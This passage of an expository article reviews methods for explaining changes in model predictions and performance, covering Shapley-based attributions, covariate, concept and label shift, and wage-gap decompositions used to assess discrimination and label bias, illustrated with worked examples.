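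To check ShapShift's attributions, Bewley and colleagues reweighted the data to change one conditional probability at a time, then compared the effect on the average prediction with that probability's Shapley value. The median correlation was above 0.998. Two adapted methods based on optimal transport had medians of 0.875 and 0.755 and took about ten times as long. But the test was closer to what ShapShift computes, since the researchers checked the other methods by moving data points instead of reweighting them. The correlations are good evidence that ShapShift's attributions match its own subgroup changes, but weaker evidence that it explains shifts better than the alternatives.

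A small unexplained part also doesn't make an explanation unique. Suppose nobody without a job earns more than $50,000. The bank could use a tree that splits on income first, and on employment only if income is low, without changing any applicant's prediction. The share of applicants with high incomes rises from 30 to 60 percent, and the share of the remaining applicants who have jobs rises from 43 to 50 percent.

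| First question in the tree | Employment | Income | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 11 points | 7 points | 0 |
| Income | 1.2 points | 16.8 points | 0 |

The trees give very different results because they measure different shares. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that each attribution depends on the other factors in the analysis, and they recommend always showing all the factors. For a forest, the analyst should also compare several trees with small unexplained parts, because the best tree may be only slightly better than one that gives a different explanation.

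With a neural network, the new tree may split on a feature the network ignores if that feature is correlated with one the network uses. Even a correct attribution doesn't explain why the population changed. The tumour result could reflect a change in the patients or in how laboratories tested the samples.

### When the model and the person both change

*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, from researchers at Amazon, explains the change in a prediction for a single person or other unit when both the features and the prediction function have changed. The simpler version of its method has two players, the function and the whole set of features. For a worker who had 6 years of experience under the old pay model and has 10 under the new one, the function accounts for 3 dollars of the increase in predicted pay and experience for 5, as in the two-group wage example. Averaging these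 results over many people gives the Shapley version of the two-part decomposition.

In the paper, an attribution method must satisfy two axioms, *dummy* and *completeness*, which correspond to Shapley's null-player and efficiency axioms. Switching in a fixed order also satisfies both. The purpose of averaging over orders is to avoid choosing one arbitrarily, and the paper recommends using a natural order where one exists.

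A more detailed version treats each feature as a separate player alongside the function, so it has the problem that the Owen value avoids. But following the same worker over time solves the pairing problem from the previous section, because the analyst combines that worker's earlier and later features and doesn't have to choose which people's features to mix.

#### Earnings in 1976 and 1982

The paper's case study follows 595 American heads of household from 1976 to 1982 and uses a separate linear equation for each year. Earnings rose for 585 of them. The change in the equation accounts for about 76 percent of the average increase, and changes in the workers' features account for 24 percent, mostly through six more years of experience. Education's share is zero because nobody's education changed.

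The paper describes the total increase as 9 percent, but that is the percentage change in the logarithm of earnings. For the person with the largest increase, the logarithm rose from 6.2 to 8.3, which the paper describes as 34 percent, although that person's earnings became about eight times as large. If the average also started near 6.2, a 9 percent rise in the logarithm means roughly 75 percent higher earnings. Consumer prices in the United States rose by about 70 percent over those years, so unless the data are adjusted for inflation, much of the "change in the equation" may be inflation rather than the economic restructuring the paper discusses.

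The published equations also have no intercept. This would help explain why they appear to account for 99 percent of the variance, since software often measures the fit of such equations from zero instead of from the average. Without an intercept, a general rise in pay has to appear in the coefficients of features such as weeks worked, which can distort the features' shares. The example illustrates the calculation well, but the 76 and 24 percent figures are doubtful as findings about American wages.

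#### Two paradoxes

A person's attributions can be zero even when both the function and the person's data have changed. Suppose the function changes from x to −x while the person's x changes from 1 to −1. The prediction is 1 before and after. Each change contributes −2 if it happens first and +2 if it happens second, so both averages are zero. The paper calls such cases contrived, but a milder version arose from plausible numbers in the blood-pressure example.

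The attributions also depend on how often the analyst measures. If the employer introduces the new pay model when the worker has 6 years of experience, the change in function adds 2 dollars, and four more years of experience under that model add 6. An analyst who compares only the beginning and the end attributes 3 dollars to the function and 5 to experience. For the same reason, quarterly attributions don't necessarily add up to annual ones. The quarterly figures are usually more informative because they use the states that actually occurred.

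### Matching the method to the question

| Question | What changed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does the new model treat differently for this person? | Model | Subtract Shapley attributions that use the same background |
| Which updates need a closer look? | Model | Delta-Audit |
| Which subgroups moved the average prediction? | Inputs | ShapShift |
| Why did this person's prediction change since last year? | Both | *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* |
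| How much of the change in the average came from the model? | Both | Two-part decomposition, with both orders |

(Explaining a change in accuracy also requires the actual outcomes.)

An analyst can combine these methods. Suppose the bank replaces its model after the mix of applicants has changed, and the new model raises the average approval rate for the new applicants from 58 to 62 percent. The analyst can use ShapShift with the old model to explain the 18 points that came from the change in applicants. The other 4 points come from the change of model.

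If those applicants also serve as the background, subtracting their attributions and averaging the results leaves all 4 points in the baseline. Comparing Anna with Ben gives the opposite attributions to comparing Ben with Anna, so every feature's average is zero. To get a useful division among features, the bank has to choose a different reference group, such as the applicants it accepted last year, and use it for both models.

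## Explaining why a model performs worse on new data

A bank can explain why its average credit score changed without knowing who repaid their loans, but it needs that information to explain why the scores became less accurate. It then decomposes the change in the model's average error, just as the original Blinder-Oaxaca method decomposes a difference in average wages.

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one, and accuracy is 1 minus the average of this loss. Accuracy can fall even if the model stays the same. The distribution of features, P(X), may have changed so that the data now include more people of a kind the model predicts badly. Machine-learning researchers call a change in P(X) *covariate shift*, and it produces the composition effect. Or the distribution of outcomes among people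 with the same features, P(Y|X), may have changed, so that the model is now wrong about people it used to classify correctly. A change in P(Y|X) is called *concept shift*, and it produces the structure effect. In the notation m(f, P), f(x) now stands for the model's accuracy on people with features x.

### An example with two age groups

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days. The model's accuracy fell from 0.90 last year to 0.78 this year.

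| | Share of patients last year | Share this year | Accuracy last year | Accuracy this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Younger** | 80% | 60% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| **Older** | 20% | 40% | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Combining this year's patients with last year's accuracy in each age group gives 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.86. Combining last year's patients with this year's accuracy gives 0.84. These are the two crossed averages, and the 0.12 of lost accuracy splits as follows:

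| Order of switching | Loss from changed patients | Loss from changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, then outcomes | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Outcomes, then patients | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The interaction is 0.02. It arises because accuracy fell most for older patients, who also became more common.

The split matters because the remedies differ. If only the patients have changed, last year's records of older patients are still valid, and giving them more weight in training may help. If the outcomes have changed, a model trained on the old records learns an outdated relation, and the hospital needs new records.

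### Estimating the crossed averages by reweighting

With dozens of features there is no small table to work from, so the analyst reweights the records. To estimate the 0.86, the analyst takes last year's patients and counts each older one 0.4/0.2 = 2 times and each younger one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. To estimate the 0.84, the analyst takes this year's patients and uses the inverse weights, 0.5 and 1.33. A classifier that predicts which year a patient comes from supplies the weights, as it did for wages. (Adding a regression of the loss on the features makes the estimate doubly robust.)

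Zhang and colleagues, in *Why did the Model Fail?*, reweight only the old records, even for a change in outcomes. For that change, each record's weight is the frequency of its outcome among similar patients this year divided by the frequency last year. In the example, correct predictions for older patients get a weight of 0.60/0.74 = 0.81 and wrong ones get 0.40/0.26 = 1.54. To estimate this ratio, the analyst trains two classifiers to predict whether a record is from this year, one using the features and the outcome and the other using only the features, and divides the first one's odds by the second's. The analyst multiplies the weights for different changes to combine them, so a few classifiers are enough for every combination.

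Both versions need outcomes from the new data, and both need common support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes the usual measure of concept shift as ill-defined without common support. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses this problem by dividing the lost performance into three parts: an increase in hard examples that were common in training, changed outcomes, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. This seems better than relying on extrapolation to divide the loss between covariate and concept shift.

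### Causal mechanisms as players

Attributing a change to P(X) or P(Y|X) is often too broad to act on. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) divides the change more finely with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a *mechanism*, its distribution given its direct causes, and a Shapley calculation divides the change among these mechanisms.

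Budhathoki and colleagues applied this method to 30,718 US census records from 1994, using a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. Nearly all of the difference between men's and women's chances of earning over $50,000 came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues used the same two features with pay data for 2015 and found mostly a structure effect. The two studies used different outcomes and years, so their results need not conflict. Budhathoki and colleagues also tested whether each mechanism differed between the sexes, and may have counted a difference as zero if it was too small for the test to detect.

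Zhang and colleagues adapted a method for explaining changes in a variable's distribution or average so that it explains changes in a model's loss. The two uses can give very different results. A large change in a feature has no effect on performance if the model's errors don't depend on that feature, and some changes improve performance.

The effect of one change on the loss can also depend on another change. Zhang and colleagues derive formulas for a model that predicts 0.9 times a single feature, with squared error as the loss. They start with an outcome equal to the feature plus noise, where the feature has mean 0 and variance 0.5. Suppose the feature's mean then rises to 1 and the outcome becomes 1.4 times the feature plus noise. The average loss rises by 0.37. The change in the feature adds only 0.01 if it comes first, because the model is still nearly right, but 0.25 if it comes after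 the change in the relation between feature and outcome. The Shapley values are 0.13 for the change in the feature and 0.24 for the change in the relation.

Their main test with medical data used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some older patients to create a known shift, and applied it to four hospitals in the South. The Brier score, an average squared error for predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5 percent, to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss of performance by 36.6 percent and worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the 250 available Southern patients.

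The test shows that the method can find a shift the researchers deliberately introduced and that acting on the result helps. It is less informative about the other 70 percent, because nobody knows the right answer there. In a second study, with tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to P(X). This result deserves more caution because the weights are least reliable when images from different hospitals are easy to tell apart, as they often are.

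*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same approach to models that outline structures in medical images. Its players include the scanner and the protocol experts follow when annotating the images. These are useful players because a hospital can change either one.

### Splitting by outcome instead of by features

So far, the analyst has described the data as P(X) times P(Y|X). Another way to describe the data is P(Y), how common each outcome is, times P(X|Y), how features are distributed among people with that outcome. A change in P(Y) alone is called *label shift*. If flu becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, only P(Y) has changed. An analyst who uses P(X) and P(Y|X) will find that both have changed, because more patients have a fever and a fever is more often a sign of flu.

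The choice can completely change the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital's model predicts "no return" for everyone, because the risk is below 50 percent in both age groups. Its accuracy is then the share of patients who don't return, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.78 means the return rate rose from 10 to 22 percent. The change in P(Y) therefore accounts for the whole loss, whichever part the analyst switches first.

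Now suppose instead that the model predicts a return for every older patient, with the same accuracy in each age group as before. Nearly all the loss then comes from P(X|Y). The Shapley values are:

| Prediction for older patients | Features | Outcomes given features | Frequency of outcomes | Features given outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No return | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Return | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.008 | 0.112 |

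Averaging over orders can't resolve this disagreement, because every order switches the parts of the same split. For the model that always predicts "no return", the order makes no difference when splitting by outcome, yet the attribution still differs from the one obtained by splitting by features.

Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing between the two splits requires knowing what causes what. Age and earlier illnesses come before a return to hospital, so predicting a return from them favours P(X) and P(Y|X). A disease causes its symptoms, so predicting the disease from them favours P(Y) and P(X|Y). When they simulated a change in P(Y|X) alone, splitting by features correctly attributed nothing to P(X), while splitting by outcome attributed non-zero amounts to both P(Y) and P(X|Y). They say the second result may still be meaningful but is less succinct.

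If P(X|Y) is the same in both years and P(Y|X) is not, label shift is the simpler explanation. But if every part has changed, as in the hospital example, the data fit both descriptions equally well.

Researchers have made different choices even with the same source of data. Zhang and colleagues took their intensive-care records from the eICU database. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also uses eICU, but it compares subgroups of patients and separates the effect of outcome frequency from other reasons performance differs. It reports a "quite dramatic" label-shift effect. An analyst who doesn't know the causal direction, or whose features include both causes and symptoms, should report both splits.

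### Dividing the loss among features

The Blinder-Oaxaca formulas can divide a performance gap among features if the expected loss is a linear function of them. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, object that this is a strong assumption and that the terms are hard to interpret when it fails. It often fails because a classifier makes most of its mistakes on borderline cases, so the loss tends to rise and then fall as a risk factor increases, which a linear function can't represent.

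Their alternative works at two levels. At the upper level, they switch three things in a fixed order, without averaging over orders: baseline features such as age and sex, then the other features given the baseline ones, then the outcomes. At the lower level, they use Shapley values to divide the effects of the other features and of the outcomes among individual features.

These Shapley values divide the variation in performance change across different kinds of patients. Features get credit according to how well changing only some of them reproduces that variation. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and a shift lowers accuracy by 10 points for women and raises it by 10 points for men. The average change is zero, but a feature that accounts for both changes gets full credit. A 60 percent share therefore doesn't mean that a feature accounts for 60 percent of the lost accuracy.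 The method also can't score the baseline features.

In one simulation, only the distribution of a feature Z1 changed, and Z1 affected another feature, Z2. The new method correctly ranked Z1 higher, whereas a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition ranked Z2 higher. In another simulation, the coefficient of a feature Z3 rose from 0.3 to 1.3. The new method ranked Z3 first, and Blinder-Oaxaca ranked it second to last. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the linear model. Another possible reason is that the Blinder-Oaxaca term multiplies the change in a feature's coefficient by the feature's mean, so the term is close to zero when the mean is.

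They also analysed two real performance gaps:

- A model trained on the general patients of a San Francisco hospital predicted readmissions with 70 percent accuracy, but only 53 percent for patients with heart failure. Most of the loss came from covariate shift. Nearly every feature's mean differed between the groups, but two diagnoses, both related to drugs or mental health, had the largest estimated shares. Doctors found this plausible, because over 80 percent of the hospital's heart-failure patients report current or past substance use.
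- A model trained in Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance with 84 percent accuracy there and 66 percent in Louisiana. Most of the loss came from changed outcomes, and income was the most important feature.

"Most" here refers to one order of switching, and the hospital example shows how much the result can change with the other order. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) also uses a fixed sequence, for credit models. It checks first for changes in composition, then for covariate shift, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model. A sequence like this is easy to audit, but it counts any interaction between the causes as part of the last one.

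### Finding the people for whom the model got worse

An average can hide where the damage is. In the hospital example, accuracy fell by 14 points for older patients and by 4 points for younger ones. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method called SHIFT (no relation to ShapShift) to find such groups when nobody has defined them in advance:

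1. The analyst chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of performance that matter.
2. The method uses part of the data to look for a subgroup with a larger loss, separately for covariate and concept shift.
3. It tests on the rest of the data whether that subgroup's loss is real.
4. If so, it tests whether a change in only a few features could explain the loss.

SHIFT switches P(X) first and P(Y|X) second, without averaging. In step 4, it highlights a feature when the test *fails* to reject that feature as an explanation, so a small dataset can leave many features highlighted because the test has little power.

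In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, when a concept shift affected only one subgroup, SHIFT detected it in 56 percent of trials, and two standard tests detected it in 26 and 6 percent. SHIFT detected a covariate shift in 94 percent of trials, and the same two tests detected it in 0 and 46 percent.

Singh and colleagues then returned to the insurance example from Nebraska and Louisiana. The new model's accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half of the Louisiana residents. Changes related to demographic features could explain the losses from both kinds of shift. The 2024 analysis had instead pointed to income, but it couldn't score sex, age and race because it used them as baseline features.

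The researchers also compared ways to repair the model. They measured performance by AUC, the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one:

| Model | Everyone in Louisiana | Subgroup where the original model did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 |
| Updated only for the subgroup and features SHIFT found | 74.8 | 67.7 |

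The targeted update did slightly better than ordinary retraining, although the confidence intervals overlap. Its main advantage is leaving the model unchanged where it still works.

Their most convincing result came from a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average and by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 41.8 percent of the patients. SHIFT ranked the number of emergency visits as the top feature for both kinds of shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift. Recording a feature differently can alter both P(X) and P(Y|X), so a feature that ranks high for both is a good reason to check the data before retraining.

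### When the new outcomes are unknown

Outcomes may arrive months after the predictions, or never. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, estimate the loss without the new outcomes. Their method pairs each new input with a similar old one by optimal transport, as Koh's does, and assumes that both have the same outcome. It then switches the new input's features back to the old input's values and uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in loss among the features.

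They prove that the estimate is nearly right if the shift barely changes the outcome probabilities of any given input. If those probabilities change by at most ε, and no loss exceeds 1, the estimated average loss is off by at most 2ε.

A dirty camera lens meets this condition because it changes the picture but not the object. The hospital example doesn't meet it. If both years had the same number of patients, the borrowed outcomes would have last year's 10 percent return rate. The estimated accuracy of the model that always predicts "no return" would then stay at 0.90 while its true accuracy fell to 0.78.

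The experiments covered nine datasets. For four sets of images, the researchers added defects such as fog, speckles and scratches, so they had both the original and altered versions of each image. They restored some of the altered pixels and compared the actual change in loss with the change the attributions implied. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, while those for two simpler methods never exceeded 0.32. In another test, they removed the top-ranked 5 percent of pixels and retrained the model. This left 20 percent of the damage for pictures of clothing but 96 percent for chest X-rays.

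In another experiment, a speech model trained only on men was tested on groups with more and more women. The attributions shifted increasingly toward the frequencies that distinguish men's and women's voices, which correctly pointed to the bias in the training data.

The results for tabular data were much weaker. The researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the average. In seven of eight tests, the correlation between the column's attribution and the actual change in loss was 0.12 or lower. The method looks promising for damaged sensors, but there is little evidence that it works for tabular data such as hospital records.

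### Cost and readability

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues at Amazon argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) that Shapley values over causal mechanisms are impractical for routine monitoring. Janzing co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the approach. With 34 variables and a year of daily data, one calculation takes minutes, and confidence intervals can take more than ten minutes. Comparisons between months, with about 30 days of data each, are unstable. The results come from a collection of fitted models that managers can't inspect, and in practice the parts usually don't add up exactly to the total.

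Their replacement uses simple arithmetic on business figures and adds a fitted relation only where one figure clearly affects another, as price affects sales. Zhou and colleagues report that it runs in 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the Shapley method.

It also uses a fixed order. The paper argues that if price affects sales, the analyst should switch price first, and that averaging over both orders includes an impossible one. This seems doubtful, because demand can rise before a company changes its price. Knowing which variable affects which doesn't show which mechanism changed first. The paper's simulations favour the fixed order when both mechanisms change, but they use that same order to define the true contributions.

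The complaint about readability is stronger. Accuracy is a weighted average over subgroups, and for such averages their rule needs only each subgroup's share and its average. A subgroup's change in share counts by how far its old accuracy was from the overall accuracy, and its change in accuracy counts by its new share. For the hospital, this gives:

| | Loss from change in share | Loss from change in accuracy |
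|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Older | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| **Total** | **0.040** | **0.080** |

The totals are the same as when the analyst switches the patients first. A manager can check every figure with a calculator and see at once that older patients account for 0.088 of the 0.12. With dozens of features, though, someone has to decide which subgroups to show. A table by age, for example, would not have revealed that two hospitals counted emergency visits differently.

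## Judging whether the unexplained part shows discrimination

Suppose the men in a company earn 3 dollars an hour more than the women, and schooling and experience account for 1 dollar of the gap. The other 2 dollars, the structure effect, are not a reliable measure of how much the company underpays women, because they include the effects of unrecorded features and leave out discrimination that has already shaped recorded ones, such as occupation. Blinder and Oaxaca both interpreted the unexplained part of the gap as discrimination in 1973.

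### When the structure effect is a treatment effect

Fortin and colleagues connect the decomposition to research on treatment effects. Suppose A's workers belong to a union and B's don't. With B as the reference group, the structure effect compares the pay of union members with that of non-members who have the same features. If that comparison is fair, the structure effect is the *average treatment effect on the treated*, here the average amount that membership adds to members' pay. With A as the reference group, it is instead the average amount that membership would add to non-members' pay.

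The comparison is fair under *ignorability*, which means that among people with the same recorded features, everything unrecorded that affects the outcome has the same distribution in both groups. Unrecorded factors can still be related to the recorded features. For example, if able people stay in school longer and nobody records ability, the coefficient on schooling will be too large, but the split into two parts is still valid as long as ability and schooling are related in the same way in both groups.

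Fortin and colleagues describe three situations in which ignorability may fail:

- Men and women may differ in how they decide whether to work. If women with poor job offers tend to stay at home, the women in the data will be unusually productive for their recorded features, and the structure effect will understate the difference in treatment.
- People may choose their group for unrecorded reasons. If union jobs attract abler workers, the apparent effect of the union includes their ability.
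- Unrecorded characteristics may respond to discrimination. A woman who expects unfair treatment may put in less effort.

An experiment in *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates the last of these. Two companies paid each participant according to a noisy measure of effort, and one of them paid members of one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, which treated everyone alike. An analyst who had that company's payroll but no measure of effort would find a structure effect in it.

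Even when ignorability holds, Fortin and colleagues doubt that the structure effect is causal when the groups are defined by sex or race. Nobody chooses or assigns sex or race the way they might union status. Many features are also partly results of group membership, so holding them fixed leaves out the effect that membership has on pay through them.

### A feature that nobody recorded

In an invented labour market, employers pay 10 dollars an hour, plus 5 dollars for a professional licence, but the analyst has no data on who holds one. In the second row below, employers also pay every worker in group B 2 dollars less than an equally qualified worker in group A.

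| | Licensed in A | Licensed in B | Average pay in A | Average pay in B | Structure effect without the licence | Structure effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal treatment** | 60% | 20% | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| **B underpaid by 2 dollars** | 20% | 60% | 11 | 11 | 0 | 2 |

The missing licence data creates the appearance of discrimination in one case and hides real discrimination in the other. A larger sample would not correct either error.

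The obvious remedy is to record more about each worker. Studies of pay usually summarise a person's career in a few numbers, such as years of experience, plus a broad category for the current job. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, instead use the whole career, recording each year as one of 330 occupations or one of several categories for people without an occupation. There are far too many possible careers for an ordinary regression, so they use CAREER, a neural network trained on about 24 million résumés to predict a person's next job. The network turns each career into a short list of numbers, called a *representation*. They then adjust the network using survey data that include pay.

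Because a representation discards information, using it instead of the full career can introduce errors in expected pay and in the odds of belonging to each group. Vafa and colleagues show that the resulting bias depends on the product of these two errors, averaged over all workers. Dropping the licence causes bias in the table because the licence affects pay and is more common in one group. If 40 percent of both groups had one, dropping it would cause no bias.

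Training the network only to predict pay doesn't guard against this bias, because a detail that adds little to the accuracy of the predictions may be closely tied to gender. Vafa and colleagues propose three other ways of adjusting the network:

- *Multi-task fine-tuning* trains it to predict pay and gender together.
- *Projection fine-tuning* alternates between the two tasks.
- *Difference-based fine-tuning* trains it to predict the pay difference between men and women with the same career.

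In simulations where the researchers knew the true unexplained gap, all three came closer to it than ordinary training did.

They then studied American workers aged 25 to 64 in surveys from 1990 to 2019:

| Adjustment | Women's pay as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Usual summaries of career, with linear regression | 88.6% |
| Full career, projection | 90.4% |
| Full career, multi-task | 90.7% |
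| Full career, difference-based | 93.4% |

The unexplained shortfall in women's pay therefore falls from 11.4 percent to between 6.6 and 9.6 percent. The direction seems solid, but the size is less certain. Each figure has a standard error of only 0.1 points, but this treats the trained network as fixed, and the three methods differ by 3 points. Vafa and colleagues prefer the difference-based result because that method did best on a measure of fit, but its advantage over projection is small enough to be chance.

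Full career histories also make common support harder to achieve, because they predict a worker's gender much better than the usual summaries do. The researchers left out workers whose estimated probability of being a woman was below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

The usual summaries omit that managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians, 83 percent of whom are men, earn more than other managers. Including this job history moves part of the pay gap from unexplained to explained. This is an improvement if the history represents skill, but it hides the effect of discrimination if employers kept women out of engineering.

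In *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers*, Vafa, Blei and Athey state that their decompositions are descriptive and don't attempt to measure discrimination. They followed full-time workers who were 25 to 35 at the start of a twelve-year period. Differences in how men and women moved between jobs widened the explained gap by 0.124 in log pay, while differences in their earlier careers narrowed it by 0.091. These results help show when the gap opens, but not why men and women moved between jobs differently.

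### Features that carry earlier discrimination

Suppose a company pays 30 dollars an hour for senior jobs and 20 for junior ones, regardless of who holds them. Its men and women are equally able, but it promotes half of the men and only a fifth of the women. Men then earn an average of 25 dollars an hour and women 22.

The whole 3-dollar gap is a composition effect if the analyst includes the post as a feature, and a structure effect if the analyst leaves it out. Leaving it out is right here, but only because we assumed equal ability. If the payroll were the same but the promoted men had been better qualified, including the post would be right.

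Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) call this error *included-variable bias* in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion. This requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for the diploma would have compared Black and white employees with the same schooling, so it would have missed the effect of the rule Griggs was challenging.

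Bohren and colleagues measured how much such a comparison can miss. They asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs. The first had typically white names. The second had typically Black names and work experience drawn from the same distribution as the first. The third also had Black names, but its work experience reflected an earlier study in which Black applicants got fewer of these jobs than equally qualified white ones.

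Managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first. The gap between the first two sets, which isolates the effect of the name, was small and not statistically significant. Nearly all of the disadvantage therefore came through work experience, and a decomposition with work experience as a feature would have put that share in the explained part. The managers marked the third set down even though they knew about the earlier study and how it had shaped the résumés. In the version published in 2025, Bohren and colleagues report a further experiment with a similar effect for women in science and engineering, which came through the language of recommendation letters.

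An analyst therefore has to decide what "equally qualified" means before measuring discrimination. It could mean the same résumé, the same productivity or the same ability at the start of a career, and each definition gives a different answer. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) treats this as a choice of which features are *allowable*, meaning that the analyst accepts group differences connected with them. It points out that versions of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition differ in which features they treat as allowable. Statistics can't settle this, so analysts should justify each feature they include.

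### Asking what would shrink the gap

In *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) ask how much a gap would shrink if both groups had the same distribution of a particular feature. This requires imagining a change in something like education rather than in a person's race.

They re-analysed data on American men who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. By 2006, Black men's average log pay was 0.41 lower than white men's. The economist Roland Fryer had found that most of this gap disappeared after controlling for test scores from the men's youth. Family circumstances in childhood might affect both test scores and pay, however, and Fryer had not adjusted for them. Jackson and VanderWeele did:

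| What both groups would share | Remaining gap in log pay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Family circumstances in childhood | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores | 0.14 | 66% |
| Both | 0.11 | 74% |
| Years of education | 0.30 | 27% |

In a linear model, the reduction in the second row equals the test-score term of a detailed decomposition whose regression also includes family circumstances. Including them keeps their influence out of the test-score coefficient but does not remove the difference in family circumstances itself.

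The term for family circumstances in the same regression can't be interpreted this way. It is only about 0.03 (0.14 − 0.11), yet equalising family circumstances would shrink the gap by 0.11, because better circumstances would also raise test scores. A detailed decomposition can therefore badly understate the effect of changing an earlier feature, even when it gives the effect of changing a later one.

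Even the test-score result needs strong assumptions. It holds only if, among men of the same race, age and family circumstances, nothing unrecorded affects both test scores and pay. This is the ignorability assumption, applied to the feature (test scores) instead of the group (race). The simple formula also fails if race influences something later in childhood, such as the quality of a boy's school, that affects both his scores and his pay. Jackson and VanderWeele give a more general formula for that case, but it needs data on the school. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) offers a way to check how sensitive some estimates of this type are to unrecorded factors.

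The estimate is also imprecise. The remaining gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible both with the gap disappearing and with most of it remaining. The difference between 66 percent for test scores and 27 percent for years of education also raises a practical problem, because a government can add a year of school much more easily than it can equalise scores.

Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, object that equalising a feature at random can change both how many people in a group have it and which people have it. Suppose training raises pay by 10 dollars for half the workers in each group and does nothing for the rest. Half of each group is trained, and in group B the trained workers are exactly those who benefit, so training raises B's average pay by 5 dollars. If B's workers were instead assigned training at random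 at A's rate, half would still be trained, but only about half of those would benefit, and the average gain would fall to 2.50 dollars. Yu and Elwert therefore separate how many people in each group get the treatment from how well it reaches those who benefit. The linear formula can't show this difference, because it assumes that everyone in a group benefits equally.

None of these figures measures discrimination by employers. The remaining 0.14 may come from unrecorded features, and the part explained by test scores may include the effects of discrimination in schools. The method is more useful for deciding where to intervene than for determining who is responsible.

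### Auditing a model that learned from biased outcomes

In the usual decomposition, the outcome is a fact such as an hourly wage. A model that selects applicants is often trained on human judgements instead, which may be biased. Suppose male and female applicants deserve the same average score of 12, but past assessors gave men an average of 13 and women 11. A university trains one model on these scores without using gender as an input. As before, the composition effect is the gap in mean predicted scores, and the structure effect is the difference in mean residuals.

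| What the other features reveal | Average prediction, men | Average prediction, women | Composition effect | Structure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about gender | 12 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Gender, almost exactly | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

The first model is fair but has a large structure effect, because its residuals are measured against unfair scores. The second fully reproduces the assessors' bias and has a structure effect of zero. An auditor who took the structure effect as a measure of the model's bias would approve the biased model.

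The second row is realistic. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and altered the admissions scores to favour men by a known amount. They trained models on *embeddings* of the application documents, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, without gender as an input. The embeddings still predicted gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6 percent.

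To measure bias, they compared a model's scores for male and female versions of the same application. By their formula, adding one point to men's scores and subtracting one from women's widens that difference by about 1.8 points, out of a possible 2. At the largest bias they tried, 2.5 points, the top fifth of applicants contained almost no women.

Removing names, pronouns and similar clues before making the embeddings helped only partly, since a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.3 percent. Replacing the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience, worked better. Models trained on these measures gave almost the same score to both versions of an application.

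A model can pass that test and still be unfair. In another experiment, Isley and colleagues biased the scores toward applicants with degrees in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The models with relevant measures again showed no bias between the two versions, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias in the scores grew. Degree subject was a legitimate feature, but the models gave it unjustified weight, which changing the applicant's name can't reveal.

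*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also finds that biased outcomes for a disadvantaged group consistently harm a model's performance for that group. Even when the bias is fairly weak, leaving the group out of the training data may serve its members better.

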